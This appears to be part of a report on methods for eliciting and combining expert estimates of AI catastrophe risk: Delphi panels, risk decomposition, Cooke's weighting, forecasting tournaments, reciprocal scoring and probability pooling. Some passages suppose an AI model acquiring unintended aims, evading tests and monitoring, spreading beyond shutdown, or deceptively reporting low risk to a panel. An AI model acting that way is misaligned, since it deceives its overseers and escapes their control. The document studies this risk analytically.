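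A second panel might also give a different answer. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates*, two groups of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely criminals would be to succeed in creating and using malware with help from AI models of varying ability. Lorenz and Fritz found that the groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points on a typical question. Both groups had followed IDEA, so the procedure did not remove the influence of who was on the panel.

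### What 272 experts said about AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study held in September, October and November 2025. Experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of respondents per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Before the later rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments.

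They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against them. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic" safety measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. AI misalignment, the risk closest to the example panel's question, came to 9% with those measures.

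These numbers are not directly comparable with a tolerance of 0.5%, because the study defined catastrophe much more broadly. It counted any outcome that killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion of damage or caused an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. A tenth of humanity is about 800 times the study's threshold for deaths. The researchers note that forecasters in tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030.

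The 18 risk categories overlap, so it would also be a mistake to combine them as if they were independent. For example, an AI that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9^18 = 85%, but the researchers warn against this reading.

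After three rounds, the experts still disagreed most about the tails, especially the probability of catastrophe. The typical expected harm was close to "substantial", the middle level, which includes accidents that kill up to 99 people. But an average score can hide disagreement about the tails. An expert who sees no chance of catastrophe and puts all 100 points on the middle level has an expected score of 3 out of 5. An expert who puts 30 points on negligible, 40 on the middle level and 30 on catastrophic has the same expected score, despite seeing a 30% chance of catastrophe.

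The experts agreed more about who was vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. The researchers counted an answer as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than half chose the median. By this test, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases in which the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those in which it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this contrast comes from the scale, because if the median is the top score, about half the experts must have chosen it, and a majority is easier to reach.

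The researchers did not apply a consensus test to severity, and the main text reports the final answers without showing how far they had moved since the first round, so readers cannot tell how much of the agreement came from the procedure. Dropouts can also make a panel appear to converge. Only 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. If two of the example panel's eight concerned members dropped out, the split would go from 13–8 to 13–6, and the sceptical side would have two-thirds of the remaining votes without persuading anyone.

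### Splitting the risk into steps

If the members of a Delphi panel estimate only the overall probability, their answers show how far apart they are but not why. Murray and colleagues break a risk into smaller quantities and use IDEA to estimate each one. In their cybercrime examples, the expected damage in a year depends on how many criminals try an attack, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a successful attack costs the victim. They then split the chance of success into the steps of an attack, such as running malicious code on the victim's computers, gaining administrator privileges and copying the victim's files.

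The same approach can locate the disagreement in the example panel. Here is how a concerned member and a sceptical one might arrive at 5% and 0.01%, with each step assuming that the ones before it have happened:

| Step | Concerned member | Sceptical member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| One of them acquires aims its developers did not intend | 50% | 25% | 2 |
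| Tests and monitoring miss this | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Nobody stops it before it kills a tenth of humanity | 50% | 0.5% | 100 |
| All four | 5% | 0.01% | 500 |

The two members nearly agree about what the models will be able to do. Most of their disagreement is about the last step, whether people could stop a dangerous model in time. If they swapped figures for that step alone, the sceptic's total would rise to 1%, above the tolerance, and the concerned member's would fall to 0.05%, below it. Swapping their figures for the second step would change neither member's verdict. The panel should therefore spend its time on the last step, and could ask for evidence on how quickly governments and companies can shut down a model that has spread to other computers. Murray and colleagues say that one use of their method is to find the most influential disagreement.

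Experts can also criticise a single step more easily than an overall estimate. Murray and colleagues asked one cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning. The expert, who knew that some values might be false, objected to all three. For example, the team had raised the chance that attackers manage to run their code from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested about 60%. The test involved only one expert and three false values, but it would be hard to run a similar one on a bare statement that the risk of catastrophe is 5%.

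Splitting the question into steps also has drawbacks. A list of steps covers only the paths to catastrophe that somebody thought of, while an expert's overall judgement may allow for others. Murray and colleagues left such unlisted paths out of their calculations to keep them simple. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms behind the same step, so combining one expert's answer to the first step with another's answer to the second can describe a scenario neither believes in. To avoid this, the team works through each expert's whole chain of estimates separately before pooling the results. In the table, the average of the two totals is about 2.5%, but averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 1.3%.

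The work is also slow. Barrett and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single ransomware scenario had ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. Murray and colleagues believe their method would also work for loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cybercrime, where there are past attacks to learn from. There is no such record for the last step in the table. Splitting the risk will show the government how much depends on the members' guesses about that step, but it won't improve those guesses.

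### When everyone moves to the middle

The main danger of asking twice is that members may change their answers just to be closer to the group. Suppose the example panel holds a second round in which nobody offers new evidence. The facilitator announces the median, 0.2%, and every member moves halfway towards it.

Halfway here means halfway in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, dividing the odds by ten covers the same distance wherever a member starts. A concerned member's 5% has odds of 1 to 19, and the median has odds of 1 to 499, which are about 26 times lower. Going halfway divides the member's odds by the square root of 26, or about 5.1, which gives odds of 1 to 97, a probability of about 1%.

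The table shows the result, and also what happens if the facilitator announces the plain average instead of the median:

| | First round | Halfway to the median (0.2%) | Halfway to the average (1.95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine members | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.14% |
| Four members | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| Eight members | 5% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Plain average | 1.95% | 0.44% | 1.37% |
| Members below the 0.5% tolerance | 13 | 13 | 9 |

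When members move towards the median, the average falls from 1.95% to 0.44%, which is below the tolerance. A government that relied on the average would keep the halt after the first round and lift it after the second, although nobody had learned anything about AI. Moving 46% of the distance to the median is enough to bring the average below the tolerance.

Almost all the change in the average comes from the concerned members, although the compromise looks fair because both camps move about the same distance in log-odds. If only the nine sceptics moved, the average would rise from 1.95% to 1.96%, even though their estimates would more than quadruple. If only the eight concerned members moved, the average would fall to 0.43%. Other kinds of average behave differently.

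The first kind of drift doesn't change a majority vote, since 13 members are still below the tolerance, but the second kind can. If the facilitator announces the average, the four members in the middle drift from 0.2% to 0.63%, and a 13–8 vote for resuming becomes a 12–9 vote against. A facilitator could therefore change the verdict by choosing which number to show. Murray and colleagues use the median at this stage to limit the influence of outliers, which is sensible in their setting, but a panel with two camps should see all 21 estimates and no summary number.

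Lorenz and Fritz examined the ransomware estimates that Barrett and colleagues collected and found that the human experts had moved towards their panel's average, though they seldom mentioned it in their written reasons. Some of them may have heard a good argument in the discussion, but the record doesn't show whether they did, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on the second-round figures.

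A member who shifts towards the other members' estimates without a new argument counts their views twice, because the panel already includes them when it combines the estimates. The shift is defensible, since someone who disagrees with 20 well-informed colleagues may well be wrong, but it deprives the government of the independent opinion it wanted from that member.

The usual safeguard against conformity is to require members to explain their revisions. Written reasons were optional in the 272-expert study, but the example panel could make them compulsory and tie them to the steps of the risk. The concerned member in the earlier table, for example, might go from 5% to 1% by lowering the last step from 50% to 10%, and would have to explain why a successful shutdown now seemed so much more likely. People can invent reasons, and a rule that burdens only those who change their minds would encourage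 stubbornness. Members who keep their estimates should therefore have to answer the strongest argument against those estimates.

The panel should also publish the first-round answers. Without them, a government that sees only 0.44% wouldn't know to ask why the estimate fell from 1.95%. A new safety test, for example, would be a good reason to trust the second round. If nobody can cite new evidence for the change, the first round is the better guide, unless the revisions only corrected misunderstandings of the question.

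### Delphi with language models

Delphi is too slow and expensive for most decisions. Lorenz and Fritz proposed a cheaper version in which language models take every role. Five instances of the same model play experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and another instance summarises their answers between rounds. People only need to write the question and collect the evidence.

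They first tested the models on questions with known answers. From published tables of how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, they removed one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Stronger models have since replaced both, so a panel today might do better. The tests show that the models can estimate such figures, but they used only one round, so they don't show that Delphi improves the estimates.

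The comparison with human experts gave mixed results. On the malware questions, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 5 points of one of the two human groups, closer than the two groups were to each other. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, both models' median estimates were about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. Models and people tended to disagree most about distant dates and large extrapolations, where the human experts were also least certain. Forecasting AI catastrophe by 2050 also requires a large extrapolation to a distant date.

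The second round also narrowed the differences between the simulated experts far more than it should have. In the ransomware study, the gap between different characters played by the same model shrank from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5 without any new evidence, while the gap between different models playing the same character only shrank from 4.8 points to 4.4. Most of the apparent variety within a panel was therefore superficial. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by the disagreement between models.

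An AI system's estimate of the danger from AI may also partly reflect its developer's preferences, because developers train their models in how to talk about sensitive subjects, including AI risk. That developer may be the company asking for permission to resume training. Using models from several companies would help only partly, since their training data overlap.

Deception is harder to deal with. The concerned camp fears, among other things, that a model could hide its aims, and such a model would have a strong reason to say that the risk is low. Suppose an honest model would give a reassuring estimate 90% of the time and a deceptive one 95% of the time. A panel that thought there was a 1% chance of deception would still think the chance was about 1% after hearing a reassuring answer. The answer is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model is deceptive, even if the model is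 accurate about ransomware.

There is also no good test of whether models can judge this kind of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls early results with simulated experts promising and recommends using these experts in a structured process such as Delphi. But it notes that existing forecasting benchmarks don't yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

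Language models could still help the example panel before its members answer. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates of ransom payments were oddly low. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and found that most of the simulated experts had multiplied two figures from the briefing, the 30% of victims who pay and the $550,000 those victims pay, when the question was only about the second. After the researchers reworded the question and ran it again, most of the gap disappeared. A panel could test its own questions in the same way, and could ask models to suggest paths to catastrophe that its members had missed.

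The panel should not pool the models' estimates with its own. Another copy of a model costs almost nothing, so anyone who could add copies could choose the verdict. If each copy estimated the added risk at 0.1%, 76 copies would be enough to bring the panel's first-round average below the tolerance.

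## Weighting experts by their record

So far, each of the example panel's 21 members has counted equally, whether the panel votes or takes an average. But most people put more trust in a forecaster whose forecasts have usually come true, and a panel could likewise give more weight to members with better records. If the members with the best records were mostly sceptical or mostly concerned, that might settle the dispute.

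The panel would have to test its members to find the good forecasters, because it can't pick them by reputation. The mathematician Roger Cooke reports in the magazine Resources that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

### Cooke's classical model

Since the 1980s, Cooke has developed a method he calls the classical model, which turns experts' test results into weights. It starts with test questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organisers know or soon will. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

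For every question, each expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. These values mark off four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers over many questions if the expert is well calibrated.

Suppose ten test questions have answers between 0 and 100, and the true answers are 22, 33, 38, 44, 47, 52, 55, 58, 63 and 68. To keep the arithmetic simple, Clara answers 30, 50 and 70 to every question, and David answers 40, 50 and 60.

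| | Expected | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product of the two scores | | 0.376 | 0.016 |
| Weight | | 96% | 4% |

To get the calibration score, Cooke first measures how far the expert's results are from the expected ones:

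2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

Here N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell into an interval, and p is the share that should have. Σ means summing over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. Clara's result is 20 × (0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45)), or about 1.5, and David's is about 10.6. If an expert's probabilities are right, this number approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which shows how large a mismatch to expect from luck. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a mismatch at least as large. It is 68% for Clara and 1.4% for David, whose ranges missed half the answers.

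An expert who gives enormous ranges can be well calibrated and still tell the panel almost nothing, so Cooke also uses an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the score is Σ p × ln(p/r), where r is the interval's share of the whole range of possible answers. Cooke averages it over all the questions. Clara's values divide the range into shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so her score is 0.55. David's range is half as wide, and his score is about twice as high.

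Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. David's narrow ranges don't make up for his poor calibration, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. In a typical study, the best and worst experts' calibration scores differ by four or more orders of magnitude.

The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, so a cut-off of 0.05 would leave Clara to decide alone. Cooke chooses the cut-off by trying different values and keeping the one at which the combined answer scores best on the test questions. He also needs a cut-off for his proof that experts do best in the long run by stating what they really believe.

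With only ten questions, small changes in the true answers can change the weights a lot. If the second and third true answers had been 41 and 42 instead of 33 and 38, David would have missed three answers instead of five. His calibration score would have been 0.31, and he would have had 49% of the weight.

### Does it improve the answers?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies done since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. The experts did surprisingly badly, with about three-quarters having calibration scores below 5%, so luck is unlikely to explain most of their errors.

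The method makes sense only if some experts really are better than others. To check this, Cooke and his co-authors took 49 studies and, in each one, shuffled the answers to each question among the panel members 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average calibration should rank in the top 5% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies. It ranked that high in 20. The researchers still expect that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

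They also tested the weights on questions they had not used to set them. In a study with ten test questions, they set the weights on eight, scored the result on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* describes an earlier analysis of 62 studies that also favoured performance weights.

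Other statisticians have doubted whether a good score on one set of questions carries over to the next, and the new results partly support them. On new questions, performance weights gave an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Performance weights still scored better overall because they produced narrower ranges. This trade-off is awkward for a panel worried about rare disasters, which may lie outside the narrower ranges. The studies with the largest gains on the original questions also did not reliably have the largest gains on new ones (the rank correlation was 0.5).

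Weighting seems to add even less if the panel wants only a best estimate. The simplest method, averaging the experts' middle values, gave 533 for the beef samples. Over all the questions, its typical error was 1.65 times that of performance weighting and 1.46 times that of averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights. Equal weighting's error was therefore only about 13% larger than performance weighting's, and most of the gain over the simplest method came from asking for ranges and combining them properly. Even the 13% may overstate the benefit of weighting, because the researchers measured these errors on the same questions that had set the weights.

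Cooke is judging his own method, but he and his colleagues have published the data. The results reasonably support testing experts on volcanoes, food poisoning or fire safety, where the test questions closely resemble the ones the panel must answer.

### When two or three people decide

Performance weighting often gives nearly all the weight to a few people. A 2019 ice-sheet study by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues had 20 experts and 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated its weights using all 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Only eight of the 20 experts ever got any weight. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1, or all the weight, depending on which three questions the researchers left out.

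In the example panel, the eight concerned members hold 38% of the weight if all 21 members count equally. Even if the nine sceptics hold all the remaining weight, the concerned members' share must fall below about 10% to bring the weighted average under the 0.5% tolerance. Suppose the test results are unrelated to members' views on catastrophe, and the members who pass the cut-off share the weight equally. If only one member passes, there is a 62% chance that this member is from outside the concerned camp and training resumes. The chance that no concerned member passes is 37% if two members pass and 22% if three do. The verdict then depends on who happened to do well on ten or 20 questions, and on how many members passed the cut-off.

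The panel should recalculate the verdict after leaving out each test question and each member in turn, which takes little work. If the verdict changes, the weights are too fragile to justify it.

### No test question resembles the event

A more basic problem is that a panel on AI catastrophe can't test its members on similar events. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan, who pointed out that nobody can verify apocalyptic predictions by experiment, "at least not more than once". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same difficulty for forecasters. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and short-term results that can stand in for the long-term ones are hard to find.

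A useful record would take too long to build up. Suppose governments approved one programme after another, each as risky as the example panel's. Each programme that ended safely would count slightly against the concerned members, who had put the chance of a safe outcome at 95%, compared with the sceptics' 99.99%. It would take about 45 safe programmes to shift the odds between the two camps by a factor of ten towards the sceptics. A single catastrophe would shift them by a factor of 500 towards the concerned members, but that evidence would come too late to prevent it.

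A panel can't check small probabilities with ordinary test questions either. Suppose a member gives a 0.01% chance to each of ten unrelated events that really have a 5% chance. There is a 60% chance that none of them happens, which would make the member look perfect. Karger said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

The panel could still write test questions about AI, such as how well a new model will do on a certain benchmark. But these mostly cover what models will be able to do, and the concerned and sceptical members in the earlier breakdown nearly agreed on that. They mainly disagreed about whether anyone could stop a dangerous model in time, which no benchmark measures. Predicting capabilities well is only weak evidence of good judgement about whether a dangerous model could be stopped.

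### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence on whether short-term records can settle the dispute comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They answered questions about short-term developments and about catastrophe and extinction up to 2100. The institute paid them for accuracy and for arguments that improved others' forecasts.

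Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Ratio | 35 | 7 | 6 |

The AI experts may have been unusually concerned to begin with. About 42% of all the experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement worry about existential risk.

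Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially moved the other. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits this explanation. But the superforecasters didn't move either, and some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, they recalled waiting more than a week for replies in written threads and losing motivation over the months. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

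By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts had badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI's results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

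The experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters had, and there they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A concerned member could reasonably conclude from the AI results that the experts are the ones to trust about AI, but the experts may simply have expected more from technology in general and been lucky that AI was the field that surged. Whoever chooses the test questions can therefore favour either group. A panel would have to agree on the questions before anyone knew how the members would answer, and preferably have both camps write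 them.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The two groups both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so a panel would gain much more from using the median than from preferring either group.

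The most important result for the example panel is that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. With 169 participants, a moderate correlation would probably have shown up if the test had measured skill well. But 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, measure each person's skill only roughly, which pushes any correlation towards zero. The next large batch of answers will come in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

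Even if the experts clearly beat the other camp at predicting AI progress, that wouldn't show they were right about catastrophe. Someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that people will keep it under control. As the Wave 9 figures showed, disagreement about speed accounts for about a threefold difference between members' estimates, but the example panel's estimates differ by a factor of 500. For now, the tournament gives a panel no good reason to weight either camp more heavily. If the panel used Cooke's weights anyway, the result would be close to the lottery described above, in which test scores are unrelated to members' views on catastrophe.

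### Reciprocal scoring

The tournament's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so for the long-term questions they used a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Skilled forecasters are divided into two separate groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

Suppose a forecaster, Emma, has to predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. She doesn't know what the other group will answer, but she knows its members are skilled and will research the question carefully. If she expects their errors to cancel out, her best guess at their median is her own best guess at the truth. The prize for predicting that median therefore gives her a reason to work hard on a question that nobody can check in her lifetime.

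The method can fail if everyone expects everyone else to be lazy. In an example from the paper, three forecasters win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without any research, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious work. In each case, none of them would gain by changing alone. If at least one is known to work hard whatever happens, the others have to work hard too to win, as long as they all believe careful research leads everyone to the same answer.

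That condition doesn't hold for AI catastrophe. The example panel's members have all studied the evidence carefully, but their estimates are 0.01%, 0.2% and 5%. If they have to predict the panel's median, a concerned member and a sceptic should both write 0.2%. If the panel used those predictions as its estimate of the risk, its members would seem to agree completely even though nobody had changed their mind. The panel therefore has to ask for each member's own estimate separately, as the tournament did.

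Reciprocal scoring worked well on short-term questions. Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes for being closest to the truth, a second group, under reciprocal scoring, competed for being closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win only by lottery. The first two groups' middle estimates were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group's. When the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the first group.

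A second study came closer to the example panel's task. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies or sets of policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Nobody could check these answers directly, because a country can't both adopt a policy and not adopt it. The panel's added risk likewise compares a world where training resumes with one where the halt continues. The forecasters largely agreed, and the researchers think their ranking of the policies holds up in hindsight. But epidemiologists already knew much about how infections spread, and there is no such body of knowledge about catastrophes caused by AI.

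The method also discourages people from using what only they know. An expert who has seen a worrying test result inside an AI company has an incentive to leave it out of the prediction if the other team is unlikely to have heard of it. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it (0.9^50). But if the example panel split in two, the other team would have about ten members, and the chance would be 35%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, and in a small field many members would be friends.

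In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar reports that the top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median estimate of 0.5% for a catastrophe by 2050, compared with 5% for the AI experts as a whole. A panel that trusted the top scorers would cut the experts' estimate by a factor of ten, to exactly the example panel's tolerance, based on the forecasts of five people.

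There are good reasons not to weight experts by these scores, which measured how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The most concerned participants lost points because they overestimated how worried everyone else was, which doesn't show that they were wrong about AI.

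Reciprocal scores could still help the example panel find out how well its members understand one another. Before seeing the other estimates, each member could predict each camp's median answer for every step on the path to catastrophe. If the sceptics predicted that the concerned members would put the chance of people failing to stop a dangerous model at 5%, but their median was actually 50%, the panel would know which argument the sceptics had not yet properly understood.

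## Combining the estimates into one number, or keeping them apart

Suppose the example panel has 21 private estimates and no good reason to trust one member more than another. The government wants to compare the risk with its tolerance of 0.5%, so it asks for a single number. The panel could calculate one in several respectable ways, and the choice of method determines whether the result is above or below 0.5%.

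### Three ways to pool

The linear pool is the plain average of the members' probabilities:

(9 × 0.01% + 4 × 0.2% + 8 × 5%)/21 = 1.95%

The median, as before, is 0.2%.

The logarithmic pool is an average on the log-odds scale. Multiply all the members' odds together, take the 21st root, and turn the result back into a probability. The three groups' odds are 1 to 9,999, 1 to 499 and 1 to 19, so the pooled odds are

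((1/9,999)^9 × (1/499)^4 × (1/19)^8)^(1/21) = 0.00193

That is about 1 to 519, or a probability of 0.19%. A panel would refuse if it used the linear pool and approve if it used the median or the logarithmic pool.

The three numbers also react differently when members change their minds or the government changes the membership:

| | Linear pool | Median | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 1.95% | 0.2% | 0.19% |
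| One concerned member goes from 5% to 50% | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.22% |
| One sceptic goes from 0.01% to 1 in 100 million | 1.95% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Three concerned members replace three sceptics | 2.7% | 5% | 0.47% |

High estimates dominate the linear pool, and the eight concerned members supply 98% of the total. One member's estimate of 10.5% or more is enough to bring the average up to the 0.5% tolerance, even if the other 20 say zero (10.5%/21 = 0.5%).

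The logarithmic pool is less sensitive to that kind of exaggeration but vulnerable to the opposite kind. If one member answers exactly 0%, the product of the estimates is zero, and so is the pool, whatever the other 20 members say. If one member answers 0% and another answers 100%, the pool is undefined. A panel using this method would have to forbid both answers and set a lowest permitted estimate, and the choice of that limit would affect the result.

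Exaggerating the highest or lowest estimates doesn't change the median, but when the panel has two camps, replacing a few members can change it greatly. Replacing three of the 21 members multiplies the median by 25.

### When each pool is right

The linear pool is correct if one member is right and nobody knows which. This is like drawing a lottery ticket from one of 21 drums, picked at random, where the share of red tickets in each drum equals a different member's estimate. The chance of drawing a red ticket is 1.95%.

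Averaging the probabilities also fits the way the government set its tolerance. With the benefit of success at 1 and the loss from a catastrophe at 199, resuming is worth (1 − p) − 199p, or 1 − 200p. Each extra percentage point of risk lowers that value by the same amount, so averaging the members' probabilities is equivalent to averaging their estimates of what resuming is worth. The average value is about −2.9, well below the zero from keeping the halt.

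The logarithmic pool is better if the members are all judging the same evidence and their errors are random. People tend to misjudge tiny probabilities by a multiple, and an overestimate raises the linear pool's average more than an underestimate by the same multiple lowers it. Suppose the evidence supports 0.2%. One member reads it correctly, another overstates the odds by a factor of 25 and says 4.8%, and a third understates them by the same factor and says 0.008%. The logarithmic pool cancels the two errors and gives 0.2%, but the linear pool gives 1.7%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, also suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same articles and reached different conclusions.

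Another argument for the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether the panel updates the pooled figure on new evidence or each member updates before the panel pools again. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose a safety test gives a result that is 100 times as likely if the programme would end in catastrophe as if it wouldn't. The logarithmic pool gives 16% in either order, while the linear pool gives 67% if the panel pools first and 36% if the members update first.

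Supporters of the linear pool have a good answer to this. If the average represents uncertainty about which member is right, the alarming result should also increase the panel's trust in the members who thought a catastrophe more likely. Updating the members' estimates and then weighting them equally again ignores that change in trust. If the panel adjusts the weights to reflect it, the second route also gives 67%.

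A less obvious fault of the logarithmic pool is that, when a panel splits a risk into parts, the pooled parts can add up to less than the total every member believes. Suppose one member puts the risk from misuse at 4% and the risk from loss of control at 0.01%, and another reverses the two figures. If the two events can't both happen, both members put the total risk at 4.01%. But the logarithmic pool gives about 0.2% for each part, or 0.4% in total, so the panel would approve a programme whose risk both members put at eight times the acceptable limit. The linear pool gives 2.005% for each part and 4.01% in total.

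The case for the median is mostly practical. Anyone can check the calculation, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament the median was clearly more accurate than a typical individual. But on most of the tournament's questions, errors in both directions could cancel out. A median also can't show that a large minority expects something far worse, and here that minority's estimate is ten times the tolerance.

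The linear pool seems the better choice for the example panel. If the members were making random errors around one answer, most of the estimates should lie near the middle, but only four of the 21 do. The other 17 form two groups a factor of 500 apart, which looks much more like a disagreement about how the world works. This pattern doesn't prove that they disagree in this way, because a shared teacher or employer could lead a whole group into the same mistake. But the linear pool is the easiest to manipulate, so a panel that chooses it should make members defend high estimates step by step and settle the formula before anyone sees the numbers. The panel should also use estimates made before members could drift towards the median, since that drift could by itself bring the average below the tolerance.

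### The case against pooling

Nobody on the panel believes that the risk is 1.95%, since nine members think that figure is almost 200 times too high and eight think it is less than half the true one. *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (David Keith, 1996) and *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (Granger Morgan, 2014) argue that when experts have different models of the world, analysts should not average their estimates but report them separately and test the decision under each model.

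For the example panel, the test looks like this:

| Added risk | Members | Value of resuming | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | 0.98 | Resume |
| 0.2% | 4 | 0.6 | Resume |
| 5% | 8 | −9 | Keep the halt |

The table is more useful than any of the three pooled numbers, because the government can see how bad each mistake would be and can test other options in the same way. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk but use up 2% of the benefit. It would lower the value of resuming from 0.98 to 0.97 if the sceptics are right, and raise it from −9 to about −4 if the concerned members are right. Because the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss, members who will never agree about the risk could still agree to require the safeguard. Resuming would still not be justified under the concerned model, though.

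When the models favour different choices, as they do here, reporting their estimates separately leaves the hardest step, weighting the models, to the reader. A minister who reads the table and approves the programme has implicitly given the 5% model a low weight.

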